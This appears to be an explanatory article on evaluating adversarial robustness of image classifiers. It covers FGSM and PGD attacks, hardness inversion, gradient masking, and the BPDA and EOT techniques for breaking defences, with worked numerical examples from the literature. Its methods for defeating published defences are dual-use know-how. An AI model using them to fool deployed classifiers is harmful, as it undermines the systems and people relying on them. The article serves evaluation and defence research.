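# Hardness inversion: what it shows when a weaker attack beats a stronger one in a robustness evaluation

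## What a robustness evaluation measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. An attack is an algorithm that searches for such an alteration. In a robustness evaluation, the evaluator runs an attack on each of a set of test inputs with known correct answers and reports the share that the model still classifies correctly. That share is the model's robust accuracy under that attack, and a higher figure makes the model look more robust.

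Researchers use robustness scores to judge defences, which are changes to a model or its training that should make it harder to fool. These scores are easy to get wrong. One sign of an error is hardness inversion, where a model scores higher against a strictly more powerful attacker than against a weaker one. The stronger attacker can do everything the weaker one can, so it should succeed at least as often. If it doesn't, the evaluator must have run the stronger attack badly, and the score overstates the model's robustness.

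### A classifier and its threat model

One example is an image classifier that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained for *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It sorts photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, into ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network takes in 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. It gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest one. It classifies 87.3% of unaltered test photographs correctly.

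Whether the network is robust depends on what the attacker may do, which the threat model specifies. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to running these evaluations, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For the CIFAR-10 network, the attacker's goal is to get any wrong label, such as "dog" or "truck" for a cat. The attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, and can raise or lower each of the image's 3,072 values by at most 8. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a stated threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

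The limit of 8 is the perturbation budget, written ε. It comes with a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. Here the rule is the max norm (also written ℓ∞), under which the size of an alteration is the size of its largest single change:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_j |x'_j - x_j| \le \varepsilon$$

Here x is the original photograph and x′ is the altered one. Changing all 3,072 values by 8 uses no more of the budget than changing one of them by 8. Many papers rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1, which makes the same budget 8/255, or about 0.031, so the scale is worth checking before comparing two results.

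*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a simple account of why a change as small as eight levels out of 255 can be enough to change a model's output. Suppose the model is linear, so that its score is a weighted sum of its inputs. The attacker moves every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. With n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the score shifts by εmn. No input changes by more than ε, but the shift in the score grows with the number of inputs, and images have thousands of them.

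The max-norm budget is a convention that some researchers criticize. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service in which attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and found no compelling case. They also note that shifting a whole image by one pixel is hard to notice yet usually counts as a large change in these norms. Carlini and colleagues accept that this threat model is highly limited, but defend it as precise enough to test. They argue that a system that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic rules.

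### Two gradient attacks

Most attacks turn the search into an optimisation problem. The attacker picks a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that rises as the network with weights θ does worse on image x with correct label y. This is usually cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If the network assigns "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a cat photograph, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.1 it is about 2.3. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, is a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each colour value, that give the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases.

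The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses these slopes once:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attacker computes the slope of the loss with respect to each colour value, keeps only the sign, and moves the value by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss. With a budget of 8, a value of 120 becomes 128 or 112. The attacker must then bring any result outside the legal range of pixel values back inside it. Goodfellow and colleagues used this single step with a budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, and a simple classifier of handwritten digits had an error rate of 99.9%.

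For logistic regression, a linear model, FGSM finds the worst alteration the budget allows. A deep network is a different matter, because the gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of x, and the loss may bend before the step ends. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and looks again after each:

$$x_0 = x + u, \qquad u \text{ random, each entry between } -\varepsilon \text{ and } \varepsilon$$

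$$g_i = \nabla_{x} L(\theta, x_i, y)$$

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\big)$$

The first line picks a random starting point within the budget. The second computes the slopes at the current image, whereas FGSM computes them only at the original image. The third moves every value by a small step size α in the direction that raises the loss, and then projects the result. For the max norm, projecting means clipping any value more than ε away from the original to the edge of the budget, and any value outside the legal pixel range back into that range. The attacker repeats the second and third lines N times and submits the last image.

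If a colour value is 120, with ε = 8 and α = 2, the random start might move it to 125. If the slope is positive, the next step takes it to 127 and the one after that to 129, which the projection cuts back to 128. If the slope later turns negative, the value can come down again. FGSM takes only one step, so it can't reverse direction like this. Mądry and colleagues used a step size of 2 and up to 20 steps, so without the projection a value could have drifted 40 levels from where it started.

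The sign and clipping steps are specific to the max norm. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives the general version, in which each norm has its own direction of steepest ascent and its own projection. The attacker can also choose the loss. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) uses a margin, which is the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any other class. The attacker lowers this margin, and the network misclassifies the input once it drops below zero. Raw scores respond more linearly than probabilities to changes in the input, which makes the search easier.

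Evaluators still run both FGSM and PGD. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), a small comparison for students, includes both to avoid relying on a single attack. FGSM alone is too weak to support a claim of robustness, and Carlini and colleagues advise against ever using it as the only attack.

### Kinds of attack

FGSM and PGD, as described above, are white-box attacks, in which the attacker may use the model's weights, code and gradients. A black-box attacker has only the model's outputs, or examples made on another model. There are three common kinds of black-box attack.

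- A score-based attack reads the model's scores or probabilities and estimates the slopes by trying small changes and watching the scores move. The tests in *FrameShield* (2025), a defence for systems that detect unusual events in video, include two attacks of this type. Both did less damage than white-box PGD with 1,000 steps, as they should.
- A label-only attack (also "hard-label" or "decision-based") gets nothing but the winning class. It is slow, because each query yields so little. According to Carlini and colleagues, black-box attacks in general can need more than 100,000 queries.
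- A transfer attack builds adversarial examples on a substitute model, where the attacker has full access, and tries them on the target. This works because different models often make the same mistakes, and it works better the more closely the substitute resembles the target.

Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class t. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both forms of FGSM. In the targeted form, the attacker replaces the correct label with t and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss for t.

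An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence under test. If the defence blurs its input before classifying it, for example, an adaptive attacker searches for alterations that survive the blurring. An adaptive attack can still miss a defence's weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen published defences they examined, although the designers of nearly every one had run their own adaptive evaluation.

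Mądry and colleagues ran several of these attacks on the CIFAR-10 network, all with a budget of 8. For the transfer attacks, they used a second, independently trained copy of the network as the substitute.

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Transfer, FGSM | 67.0% |
| Transfer, PGD, 7 steps | 64.2% |
| White-box FGSM | 56.1% |
| White-box PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| White-box PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

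The numbers are from 2017 and don't show how current models perform, but they follow the pattern expected of a sound evaluation. Accuracy drops when the attacker gains access to the weights, and drops again when the attack takes more steps.

### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

The network's true robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which no adversarial example exists within the budget, and none of the figures in the table is that number. The share excludes any photograph the network already gets wrong, since the attacker can leave it unchanged. To establish the true figure, an evaluator would have to rule out every permitted alteration of every photograph. Even if colour values could only be whole numbers, most photographs would have 17 options for each of 3,072 values. Gilmer and colleagues cite a proof that the exact computation is NP-hard in general, so no known method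 does it efficiently in all cases.

So the evaluator runs an attack, and the attack returns one altered image per photograph. Write B(x) for the set of all images within the budget of x, f for the classifier, and a(x) for the image that attack a returns. Then

$$R_{\text{true}} = \text{share of test inputs with } f(x') = y \text{ for every } x' \in B(x)$$

$$R_a = \text{share of test inputs with } f(a(x)) = y$$

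If the network classifies every image in B(x) correctly, it classifies a(x) correctly too, because a(x) is one of them. Every input that counts towards the true figure therefore counts towards the measured one, and

$$R_{\text{true}} \le R_a$$

for any attack that keeps to the rules. The reverse does not hold. When an attack fails on a photograph, there may be no adversarial example, or there may be one that the attack missed, and the measured figure is the same in both cases. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe the resulting asymmetry: one working attack is enough to break a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can work.

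A search that finds no failures can be very weak evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. A gradient attack searches far more efficiently than random sampling, provided its gradients point toward inputs that cause failures.

A bug can make an attack break the rules. If the projection lets some colour values move by 12 when the budget is 8, the attack may "succeed" with images outside B(x). Those images don't break the defence as its designers described it, but counting them can push the measured robustness below its true value.

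The measured robust accuracy is sometimes far above the true one. Uesato and colleagues call this gap a model's obscurity to an attack, though they measure loss, which a weak attack underestimates, rather than accuracy. They tested PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up an image before classifying it. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, a re-run of the original evaluation gave a robust accuracy of 75%, but a stronger attack brought it below 10%. The model and budget were the same, so the first figure was at least 65 points too high. Athalye and colleagues re-attacked the network of Mądry and colleagues at the same budget and reported 47%, in line with the original claim. This is good evidence that 47% is not very far above the true figure, but it is still an upper bound. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, which is computationally infeasible for most networks of any size.

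Evaluators compare results from several attacks because a single result doesn't show how far the measured robust accuracy is above the true value. Suppose a defended classifier has a robust accuracy of 62% under white-box PGD and 48% under a score-based black-box attack with the same budget and test images. This is a hardness inversion, because the weaker attack lowered accuracy more. A white-box attacker could also run the black-box attack, so the true robust accuracy is at most 48%.

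The term "hardness inversion" seems to come from Gilmer and colleagues, who present it as their own name for cases where "the reported robustness is higher for a strictly more powerful attacker". They call it a sign of an incomplete evaluation. The term does not appear to have caught on. Most of the literature treats the pattern as a sign of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients do not lead to adversarial examples that nonetheless exist, so earlier cases are easier to find under that heading. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, recorded the pattern before it had this name, citing a finding that models trained on FGSM examples were more robust to white-box attacks than to black-box ones and attributing it to gradient masking.

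## Which results must come in a fixed order, and what a reversal proves

For the classifier with 62% robust accuracy under white-box PGD and 48% under a black-box attack, the white-box figure is at least 14 points too high. The same reasoning applies whenever one attacker may do everything another may.

### How large the error must be

Say that an attack breaks an input when it finds a permitted alteration that meets the attacker's goal. If the weaker attacker could break an input, so could the stronger one. The true robust accuracy against the stronger attacker is therefore no higher than the true figure against the weaker one, which in turn is no higher than the figure an evaluator measures with any valid attack:

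$$R_{\text{true}}^{\text{strong}} \le R_{\text{true}}^{\text{weak}} \le R_{\text{weak}}$$

Now suppose the evaluator runs an attack on behalf of each attacker, and the stronger attacker's figure comes out d points higher, so that R_strong = R_weak + d. Then

$$R_{\text{strong}} - R_{\text{true}}^{\text{strong}} \;\ge\; R_{\text{strong}} - R_{\text{weak}} \;=\; d$$

and the stronger attacker's figure is at least d points too high.

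The real error can be much larger than d. One defence that Athalye and colleagues re-examined had 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but 67% under a transfer attack, a gap of 13 points. Their own white-box attack lowered accuracy to 30%, so the original white-box figure was at least 50 points too high. The transfer figure was also far too high, which could not be inferred from comparing 80% with 67%.

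If the two attackers differ only in what they know, their true figures are equal, because an adversarial example exists whether or not anyone can find it. Extra knowledge only makes it easier to find. But a larger budget or a looser goal can lower the true figure.

### Conditions for a valid comparison

Both attacks must be run on the same model and inputs, and every image counted as a success must satisfy the constraints on its attack. The stronger attacker's budget must be at least as large as the weaker one's.

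*A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) describes an apparent reversal caused by mismatched inputs. DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, reported that LLC, a one-step attack, succeeded 39% of the time against a network trained on adversarial examples, while ILLC, its many-step version, succeeded 16.3% of the time. But DEEPSEC tried an attack's images on the defended network only if they had already fooled an undefended one, which left 134 of 1,000 images for LLC and all 1,000 for ILLC. About 52 LLC images and 163 ILLC images fooled the defended network. DEEPSEC didn't test the other 866 LLC images on that network, so the two percentages don't show which attack is stronger.

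Different denominators can cause the same problem. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 unaltered images correctly, and still classifies 40 of those 80 correctly after an attack. One evaluator counts all 100 images and reports a robust accuracy of 40%. Another leaves out the 20 images the model already got wrong and reports 50%. The two figures differ by ten points even though the model and the attack are the same.

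The stronger attacker must also have everything that the weaker one has. Athalye and colleagues list what a threat model may reveal or hide: the architecture and weights, the training algorithm and training data, the randomness used at test time, and query access. An attacker with only the weights lacks the defender's training data, which a transfer attacker may have used to train a substitute. The simplest solution is to give the white-box attacker that data too. It also helps to check whether an attack labeled white-box is one. The DEEPSEC paper described its tests as white-box, but Carlini points out that the platform built its attacks on undefended models and replayed them on the defended ones, which makes them transfer attacks.

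Evaluators can settle most doubts by saving the altered images. Anyone can then measure how much each image differs from the original and run it through the model. If the change is within the allowed limit and the model mislabels the image, it is an adversarial example, regardless of which algorithm found it.

### Strict orders and expected orders

Some results must come in a fixed order because the stronger attacker can do everything the weaker one can, and more. A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack. An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong class, including the one a targeted attacker wants. An alteration that fits a budget of 4 also fits a budget of 8. An evaluator who reports a higher success rate for the weaker attacker has contradicted their own data.

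Carlini found a violation of this kind in DEEPSEC. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, attackers with a max-norm budget of 0.6 succeeded less often than attackers with a budget of 0.2. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for voting data, contains a more recent case. On one of its networks, the success rate of APGD, an automated version of PGD, did not rise steadily with the budget.

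Other orders are expected but not guaranteed, because they compare two algorithms that the same attacker could run. PGD usually breaks more inputs than FGSM, and an attack that follows gradients usually breaks more than one that doesn't. Athalye and colleagues call white-box iterative attacks strictly stronger than single-step ones. This is true of what an attacker is allowed to do, since someone who may take 20 steps may also stop after one, but it is too strong a claim about PGD as people usually run it. PGD then returns only its last image. It may never reach the image that FGSM would have tried, and it may pass through an adversarial example at step 12 and lose it by step 20.

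Expected orders sometimes fail. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared a gradient-free attack with established ones, measuring each against the lowest accuracy that any of them found at each budget. The gradient-free attack came closest to that accuracy on average on two of the three datasets, and the accuracy it found was never more than 5 points above the best competitor's.

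*Keep It Real* (2025) reports a mild failure and a severe one in tests of defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. Against one compressor, PGD with the true gradients was the most effective attack or a close second. At a budget of 16/255, it sometimes lost to an attack using BPDA, which runs the defence normally but replaces its gradient with that of a smooth approximation. These occasional narrow losses suggest that the evaluator should run both attacks. Against another compressor, Hyperprior, attacks through the true gradients did badly, while black-box and BPDA attacks made accuracy collapse. The true-gradient results for Hyperprior are therefore worthless as a measure of its robustness.

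Even when a stronger attack is only expected to beat a weaker one, not guaranteed to, a loss proves that its accuracy estimate is too high. If FGSM leaves 50% accuracy and PGD leaves 60% at the same perturbation budget, the true robust accuracy is at most 50%, so PGD's estimate is at least 10 points too high. An evaluator can report 50% as an upper bound but should still find out why PGD lost, because the fault that held it back may have made it miss many more adversarial examples.

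An expected order becomes guaranteed when the stronger attack also tries the weaker attack's result and keeps the best one found. If PGD tests FGSM's image first, then tests every image along its own path and submits any that the model gets wrong, it breaks every input that FGSM breaks. The same method guarantees the order across budgets, since an adversarial example found at a budget of 4 is still valid at 8.

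A minimum-norm attack has this property built in for budgets. It looks for the smallest alteration that causes an error instead of the most damaging one within a fixed budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use such attacks to record one distance d(x) per input, and compute the robust accuracy at every budget from those distances:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \text{share of test inputs with } d(x) > \varepsilon$$

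As ε grows, fewer distances exceed it, so accuracy can only fall or stay level. A budget reversal like DEEPSEC's can't occur when accuracy is computed this way.

Once an evaluator has merged the results, the order is guaranteed to be correct, so it can't serve as a check. The comparison has to use each attack's separate results, which the evaluator can merge afterwards to get the figure for the report.

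### Comparing results input by input

Average accuracies can understate an inversion or hide it completely. Take ten inputs that a model classifies correctly before any attack, and consider two possible sets of results:

| Averages | White-box attack breaks | Black-box attack breaks | White-box accuracy | Black-box accuracy | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 70% | 60% | 40% |
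| In order | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5, 6, 7 | 50% | 70% | 30% |

The black-box attack broke inputs 4, 5 and 6, which the white-box attack missed. A white-box attacker could run both attacks, leaving only inputs 7 to 10 unbroken, so the true robust accuracy is at most 40%. The white-box estimate is therefore at least 30 points too high, three times the 10-point gap between the reversed averages.

The averages, 50% and 70%, are in the expected order, so a reader who sees only them can't tell that inputs 6 and 7 are inverted. The weaker attack broke both inputs and the stronger one broke neither. True robust accuracy is therefore at most 30%, which makes the white-box estimate of 50% at least 20 points too high.

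The arithmetic is general. Let q be the share of inputs that only the weaker attack breaks and p the share that only the stronger attack breaks. Then

$$R_{\text{strong}} - R_{\text{weak}} = q - p$$

$$R_{\text{combined}} = R_{\text{strong}} - q$$

Suppose only the stronger attack succeeds on a fraction p of the inputs, and only the weaker attack succeeds on a fraction q. The robust accuracy measured with the stronger attack is then too high by at least q, but the two attacks' robust accuracies differ by only q − p. This difference shrinks as p grows, and once p is larger than q the accuracies are in the right order, even though the stronger attack still fails on inputs where the weaker one succeeds. The attacks therefore have to be compared input by input.

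The combined figure is the one to report. For a set of attacks a and n test inputs, it is

$$R_{\text{combined}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x} \min_{a} \mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x)) = y\big]$$

The bracket is 1 if the model classifies the altered image correctly and 0 if it doesn't, so an input counts as robust only if it survives every attack. Taking the minimum after averaging would give the accuracy under the single best attack, which is 60% for the reversed averages and 50% for the others. Athalye et al. and Carlini et al. both recommend taking the minimum separately for each input. All the attacks must belong to the same threat model, so an image that exceeds a max-norm limit can't count just because it stays within a limit set in another norm.

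DEEPSEC averaged over attacks instead. For the reversed results in the table, this gives 65%, which is worse than ignoring the white-box attack. Carlini objects that no attacker would pick a threat model at random, then a random attack within it, and accept the result.

A reviewer who has only average accuracies can still calculate limits on the share of images that a network classifies correctly under both attacks. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has an accuracy of 87.3% without an attack, 64.2% under a transfer PGD attack and 45.8% under a white-box PGD attack. If neither attack corrected an image that the network already had wrong, the share it classifies correctly under both is between 22.7% (45.8 + 64.2 − 87.3) and 45.8%. Later attacks on this network give good reason to think that the true share is near the top of that range, but a new defence has no such history to draw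 on.

Carlini and colleagues say that in practice the most effective single attack often comes very close to the combined figure. Results from Scionis and colleagues broadly support this for well-tested models. They ran a large pool of attacks on 30 robust models, including repeated runs from random starting points and runs aimed at each of nine wrong classes. For each input they kept the smallest successful alteration, and a run aimed at one class counted as a success if it produced any error. They then measured how much of the pool's total reduction in accuracy, summed over all budgets, was achieved by AutoAttack alone, a widely used combination of four attacks. On the 13 models they held out for testing, AutoAttack achieved at least 98% under the max norm, but under the ℓ2 norm, which measures the straight-line length of a change, it fell to 93.7% on one model.

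The gap can be far wider when an attack is working poorly. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence that combines several networks, whose reported accuracy was 48.4% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01. Tripling PGD's step size lowered accuracy to 26%. Running it for 50 steps lowered accuracy to 20%, 250 steps to 10%, and three repetitions per image to 7%. They then added an attack that starts from a distant misclassified image and moves towards the original along the boundary between right and wrong answers. This lowered accuracy to 5%, and a few more repetitions on the images still classified correctly lowered it to zero.

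The per-input check also takes less compute if the evaluator runs the slow black-box attack only on the images that the white-box attack failed to break, since the others can't be inverted inputs. Every black-box success is then an inverted input, and the fraction of all images that neither attack breaks is the combined accuracy. The evaluator doesn't get the black-box attack's own average this way, but that is the least useful of these numbers.

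Recent papers still rely on averages. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) ran AutoAttack's four components separately and, as expected, found the highest accuracy under Square, the only black-box attack among them. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compared PGD with SPSA, a score-based attack, on classifiers that work by measuring similarity to training examples. SPSA was weaker on all but one type of model, and the paper concludes that the others have no gradient masking. That conclusion is too strong, because the averages can be in the right order even if SPSA succeeds on many inputs where PGD fails. SPSA also used only 16 samples per gradient estimate for most models, so it may have been too weak to reveal a problem.

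### When chance can explain a reversal

If both attacks ran on the same inputs against a deterministic model (one that always gives the same answer to the same image), chance can't explain away a reversal. The weaker attack has found specific images within the budget that the model gets wrong every time. No significance test is necessary, because one input on which only the weaker attack succeeds proves that the stronger attack missed something.

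The attacks may still use random numbers, as PGD does for its starting point. Chance then affects whether an attack finds a successful image, but any image it finds is still valid. If a second PGD run breaks the inverted inputs, one run wasn't enough, and the original robust accuracy figure was still too high.

A reversal can arise by chance when the two attacks are run on different test images. Suppose each attack runs on a separate random sample of 1,000 images, and accuracy is near 50% on both. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so chance could easily produce a reversal of 3 or 4 points. Using the same images for both attacks removes this problem if the question is only whether the stronger attack failed on those images. Estimating how often it would fail on new images still requires ordinary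 statistics.

Published figures often don't show where the variation comes from. Carlini ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times and got success rates with a mean of 32.7% and a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of nearly 10 points, yet the DEEPSEC paper gave no error bars. Without the images, a reader comparing two attacks in its tables can't tell a real reversal from one caused by chance.

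A randomised model may classify the same altered image correctly on one query and wrongly on the next, so an evaluation must define when an image counts as broken. If that definition differs between attacks, it can create a false inversion. Suppose the model gets a certain image wrong on 5% of queries. A black-box attack that queries it up to 100 times and stops at the first error will succeed 99.4% of the time, while a white-box attack that submits the same image for a single final check will succeed 5% of the time.

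The remedy is to test the final image from each attack on fresh random draws, using the same success rule for both. For randomised defences, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong 10 times out of 10. Evaluators can also give both attacks the same random draws, so that neither benefits from an easier set. *DRIFT* (2025), a defence that filters images before classifying them, shares its random draws across paired evaluations.

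Another option is to fix the randomness to a single value and attack the resulting deterministic model. Carlini and colleagues recommend this as a test of the attack, because an attack that fails without the randomness is probably faulty. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue that white-box defences should avoid randomness where possible. They report that making a defence deterministic simplifies its evaluation without weakening a defence that is truly robust. It clearly simplifies the order check, at least, because one query with a saved image then settles the question.

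### The published signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masked gradients in 2018. The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues includes a test for each sign and adds other tests. In the table, "no higher" refers to robust accuracy.

| Comparison | Required order | Strict or expected | Athalye and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many steps against one step | Many steps no higher | Expected | Yes | Yes |
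| White-box against black-box | White-box no higher | Strict | Yes | Yes, including transfer attacks |
| Gradient attack against gradient-free attack | Gradient attack no higher | Expected | Under white-box against black-box | Yes, also for each input |
| Gradient attack against random sampling | Gradient attack no higher | Expected | Yes, with 100,000 or more samples | Yes, with 10,000 or more samples |
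| Larger budget against smaller | Larger budget no higher | Strict | Yes | Yes |
| Unlimited budget | Accuracy of 0% | Strict | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptive attack against any other | Adaptive attack no higher | Expected | No | Yes |
| Any wrong class against one chosen class | Any wrong class no higher | Strict | No | Advises running both |

The checklist includes verifying that a larger budget "strictly increases" the attack's success, but the derivation only rules out a decrease. An attack that has already broken every input cannot improve. Level results across a wide range of budgets are still suspicious when many inputs remain unbroken, and Athalye and colleagues expect a significantly larger budget to increase success significantly.

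An unlimited budget is a strict test because the attacker can replace the image with a real example of another class. A large finite budget can be almost as decisive. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a max-norm budget of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same solid grey. The model has to give all of these grey images the same label, so its accuracy on a test set with ten equally common classes can be at most 10%. A reported accuracy of 30% at that budget is enough to prove that the attack failed, without running a second attack.

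Random sampling is a poor search method, so its successes are especially informative. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying it on about a hundred inputs, with a few hundred thousand samples each. The evaluator starts with large changes and, after each success, looks only for smaller ones. If random sampling finds an adversarial example within the perturbation budget on an input where PGD found none, PGD did worse than guessing despite having a gradient to follow.

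Neither list is a complete test, and Carlini and colleagues warn that theirs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a sound evaluation. They advise examining each input that black-box attacks break but white-box attacks miss, checking whether these inputs have something in common, and working out why the white-box attacks failed on them.

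## Why a stronger attack can do worse, and how to find the cause

FGSM and PGD follow the gradient of the loss. Under gradient masking, the gradient doesn't lead to adversarial examples even though they exist, so a white-box attack can fail despite full access to the model. Black-box attacks and random sampling don't use that gradient, so they can do better than the white-box attack. Other inversions happen because the stronger attack takes too few steps, uses the wrong step size or has a bug.

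### The ICLR 2018 study

Athalye and colleagues identified the main types of masking, and a repair for each, while re-testing defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They examined the nine accepted papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking caused by how a defence is built. They broke six of these defences completely and one partly, within each paper's own threat model.

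| Defence | Gradient problem | Dataset | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
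| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The budgets differ, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. The two methods without obfuscated gradients both train the network on adversarial examples, and the study could not refute their papers' claims.

### Shattered gradients and BPDA

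A defence shatters its gradients when it includes an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or when numerical errors make the derivative wrong.

Suppose a model takes a single number as input. The original input is 0.42 and the budget is 0.1, so the attacker may submit anything from 0.32 to 0.52. The model rounds its input to the nearest 0.1, and its label flips once the rounded value reaches 0.5, so every input from 0.45 up gets the wrong label. The loss is the rounded value, since a higher value is closer to the flip.

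The values 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43 all round to 0.4, so the slope at the input, 0.42, is zero. PGD started there never moves, however many steps it takes. A random draw from the budget lands between 0.45 and 0.52, where the attack succeeds, with probability 0.07/0.20, or 35%. Ten draws all fail with probability 0.65¹⁰, or about 1.3%, so random sampling beats a white-box gradient attack here. With a random start, PGD does only as well as one random draw, because it stays where it begins.

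A score-based black-box attack does well only if its test changes are large enough to change the rounded value. For example, 0.41 and 0.43 both round to 0.4, so an attack that compares them finds no difference and fails as PGD did. With a larger change, from 0.37 to 0.47, the rounded values are 0.4 and 0.5, and the attack correctly moves up.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) repairs the white-box attack. Suppose the defence applies an operation g to the image before passing it to a network with weights θ. By the chain rule, the gradient is

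$$\nabla_x L(\theta, g(x), y) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z L(\theta, z, y)\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

where J_g(x) is the table of slopes of g's outputs with respect to its inputs. For rounding, every entry is zero wherever it is defined. BPDA picks a smooth function h that is close to g and uses its slopes instead:

$$\nabla_x L(\theta, g(x), y) \approx J_h(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z L(\theta, z, y)\big|_{z=g(x)}$$

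The model still runs forwards with the real g, and only the slopes are approximate. Many defences clean up an image without changing it much, so g(x) ≈ x and the attacker can let h be the identity, whose slopes are all one. In the rounding example, this gives a slope of one at 0.42, so PGD with a step size of 0.02 moves to 0.44 and then to 0.46, which the model rounds to 0.5.

Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in both the forward and backward passes worked much less well or not at all. The rounding example suggests why. With a budget of 0.05, the attacker can reach 0.47, which the real model gets wrong. An attacker who removed the rounding would compare 0.47 with 0.5 and conclude that no adversarial example exists.

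Thermometer encoding, the defence whose white-box accuracy fell from 80% to 30% in the earlier example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 on a ten-level scale. To apply BPDA, the study replaced each jump from zero to one with a ramp. Without adversarial training, the defence kept 50% accuracy under its designers' own attack at a budget of 0.031, but only 1% under BPDA at about half that budget. The version in the earlier example also used adversarial training, and its 30% accuracy under BPDA is lower than the 47% for adversarial training alone. According to the study, the network had trained against a weak attack and so never learned to resist a stronger one.

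Shattered gradients tend to let black-box attacks and random sampling beat white-box attacks. They can also make accuracy level off as the number of steps grows, since extra steps don't help an attack that isn't making progress.

BPDA can help even when an operation is differentiable. In *Keep It Real*, it occasionally beat true gradients at a budget of 16/255. The paper suggests that true gradients are less useful there because heavily altered images are unlike the ones the compressor was trained on.

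Numerical error can also shatter gradients in an ordinary network. *Busting the Paper Ballot* traced zero gradients in its ballot classifiers to floating-point arithmetic. The trained models often gave one class a probability of exactly 1, which saturated the loss. Modifying the loss fixed the attack.

### Stochastic gradients and EOT

Some defences make random choices each time they classify an image. The gradient from one run reflects that run's choices, which may be quite different in the next run. Later steps of PGD can then undo the progress of earlier ones. A transfer attack built on a deterministic model doesn't have this problem, so it may beat PGD. A single gradient step may also work about as well as many.

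Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average loss instead. If t is a random transformation of the image, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(\theta, t(x), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(\theta, t(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(\theta, t_i(x), y)$$

At every step, the attacker draws k transformations, computes a gradient for each and moves along the average. The error in the average is roughly proportional to 1/√k, so halving it takes about four times as many draws.

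An attack on a randomised defence may need only a few random draws per step. Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off parts of the network, and its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues used ten draws per step and lowered its accuracy to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. They also had to fix a numerical fault, because the defence divided by numbers very close to zero, which made its gradients explode.

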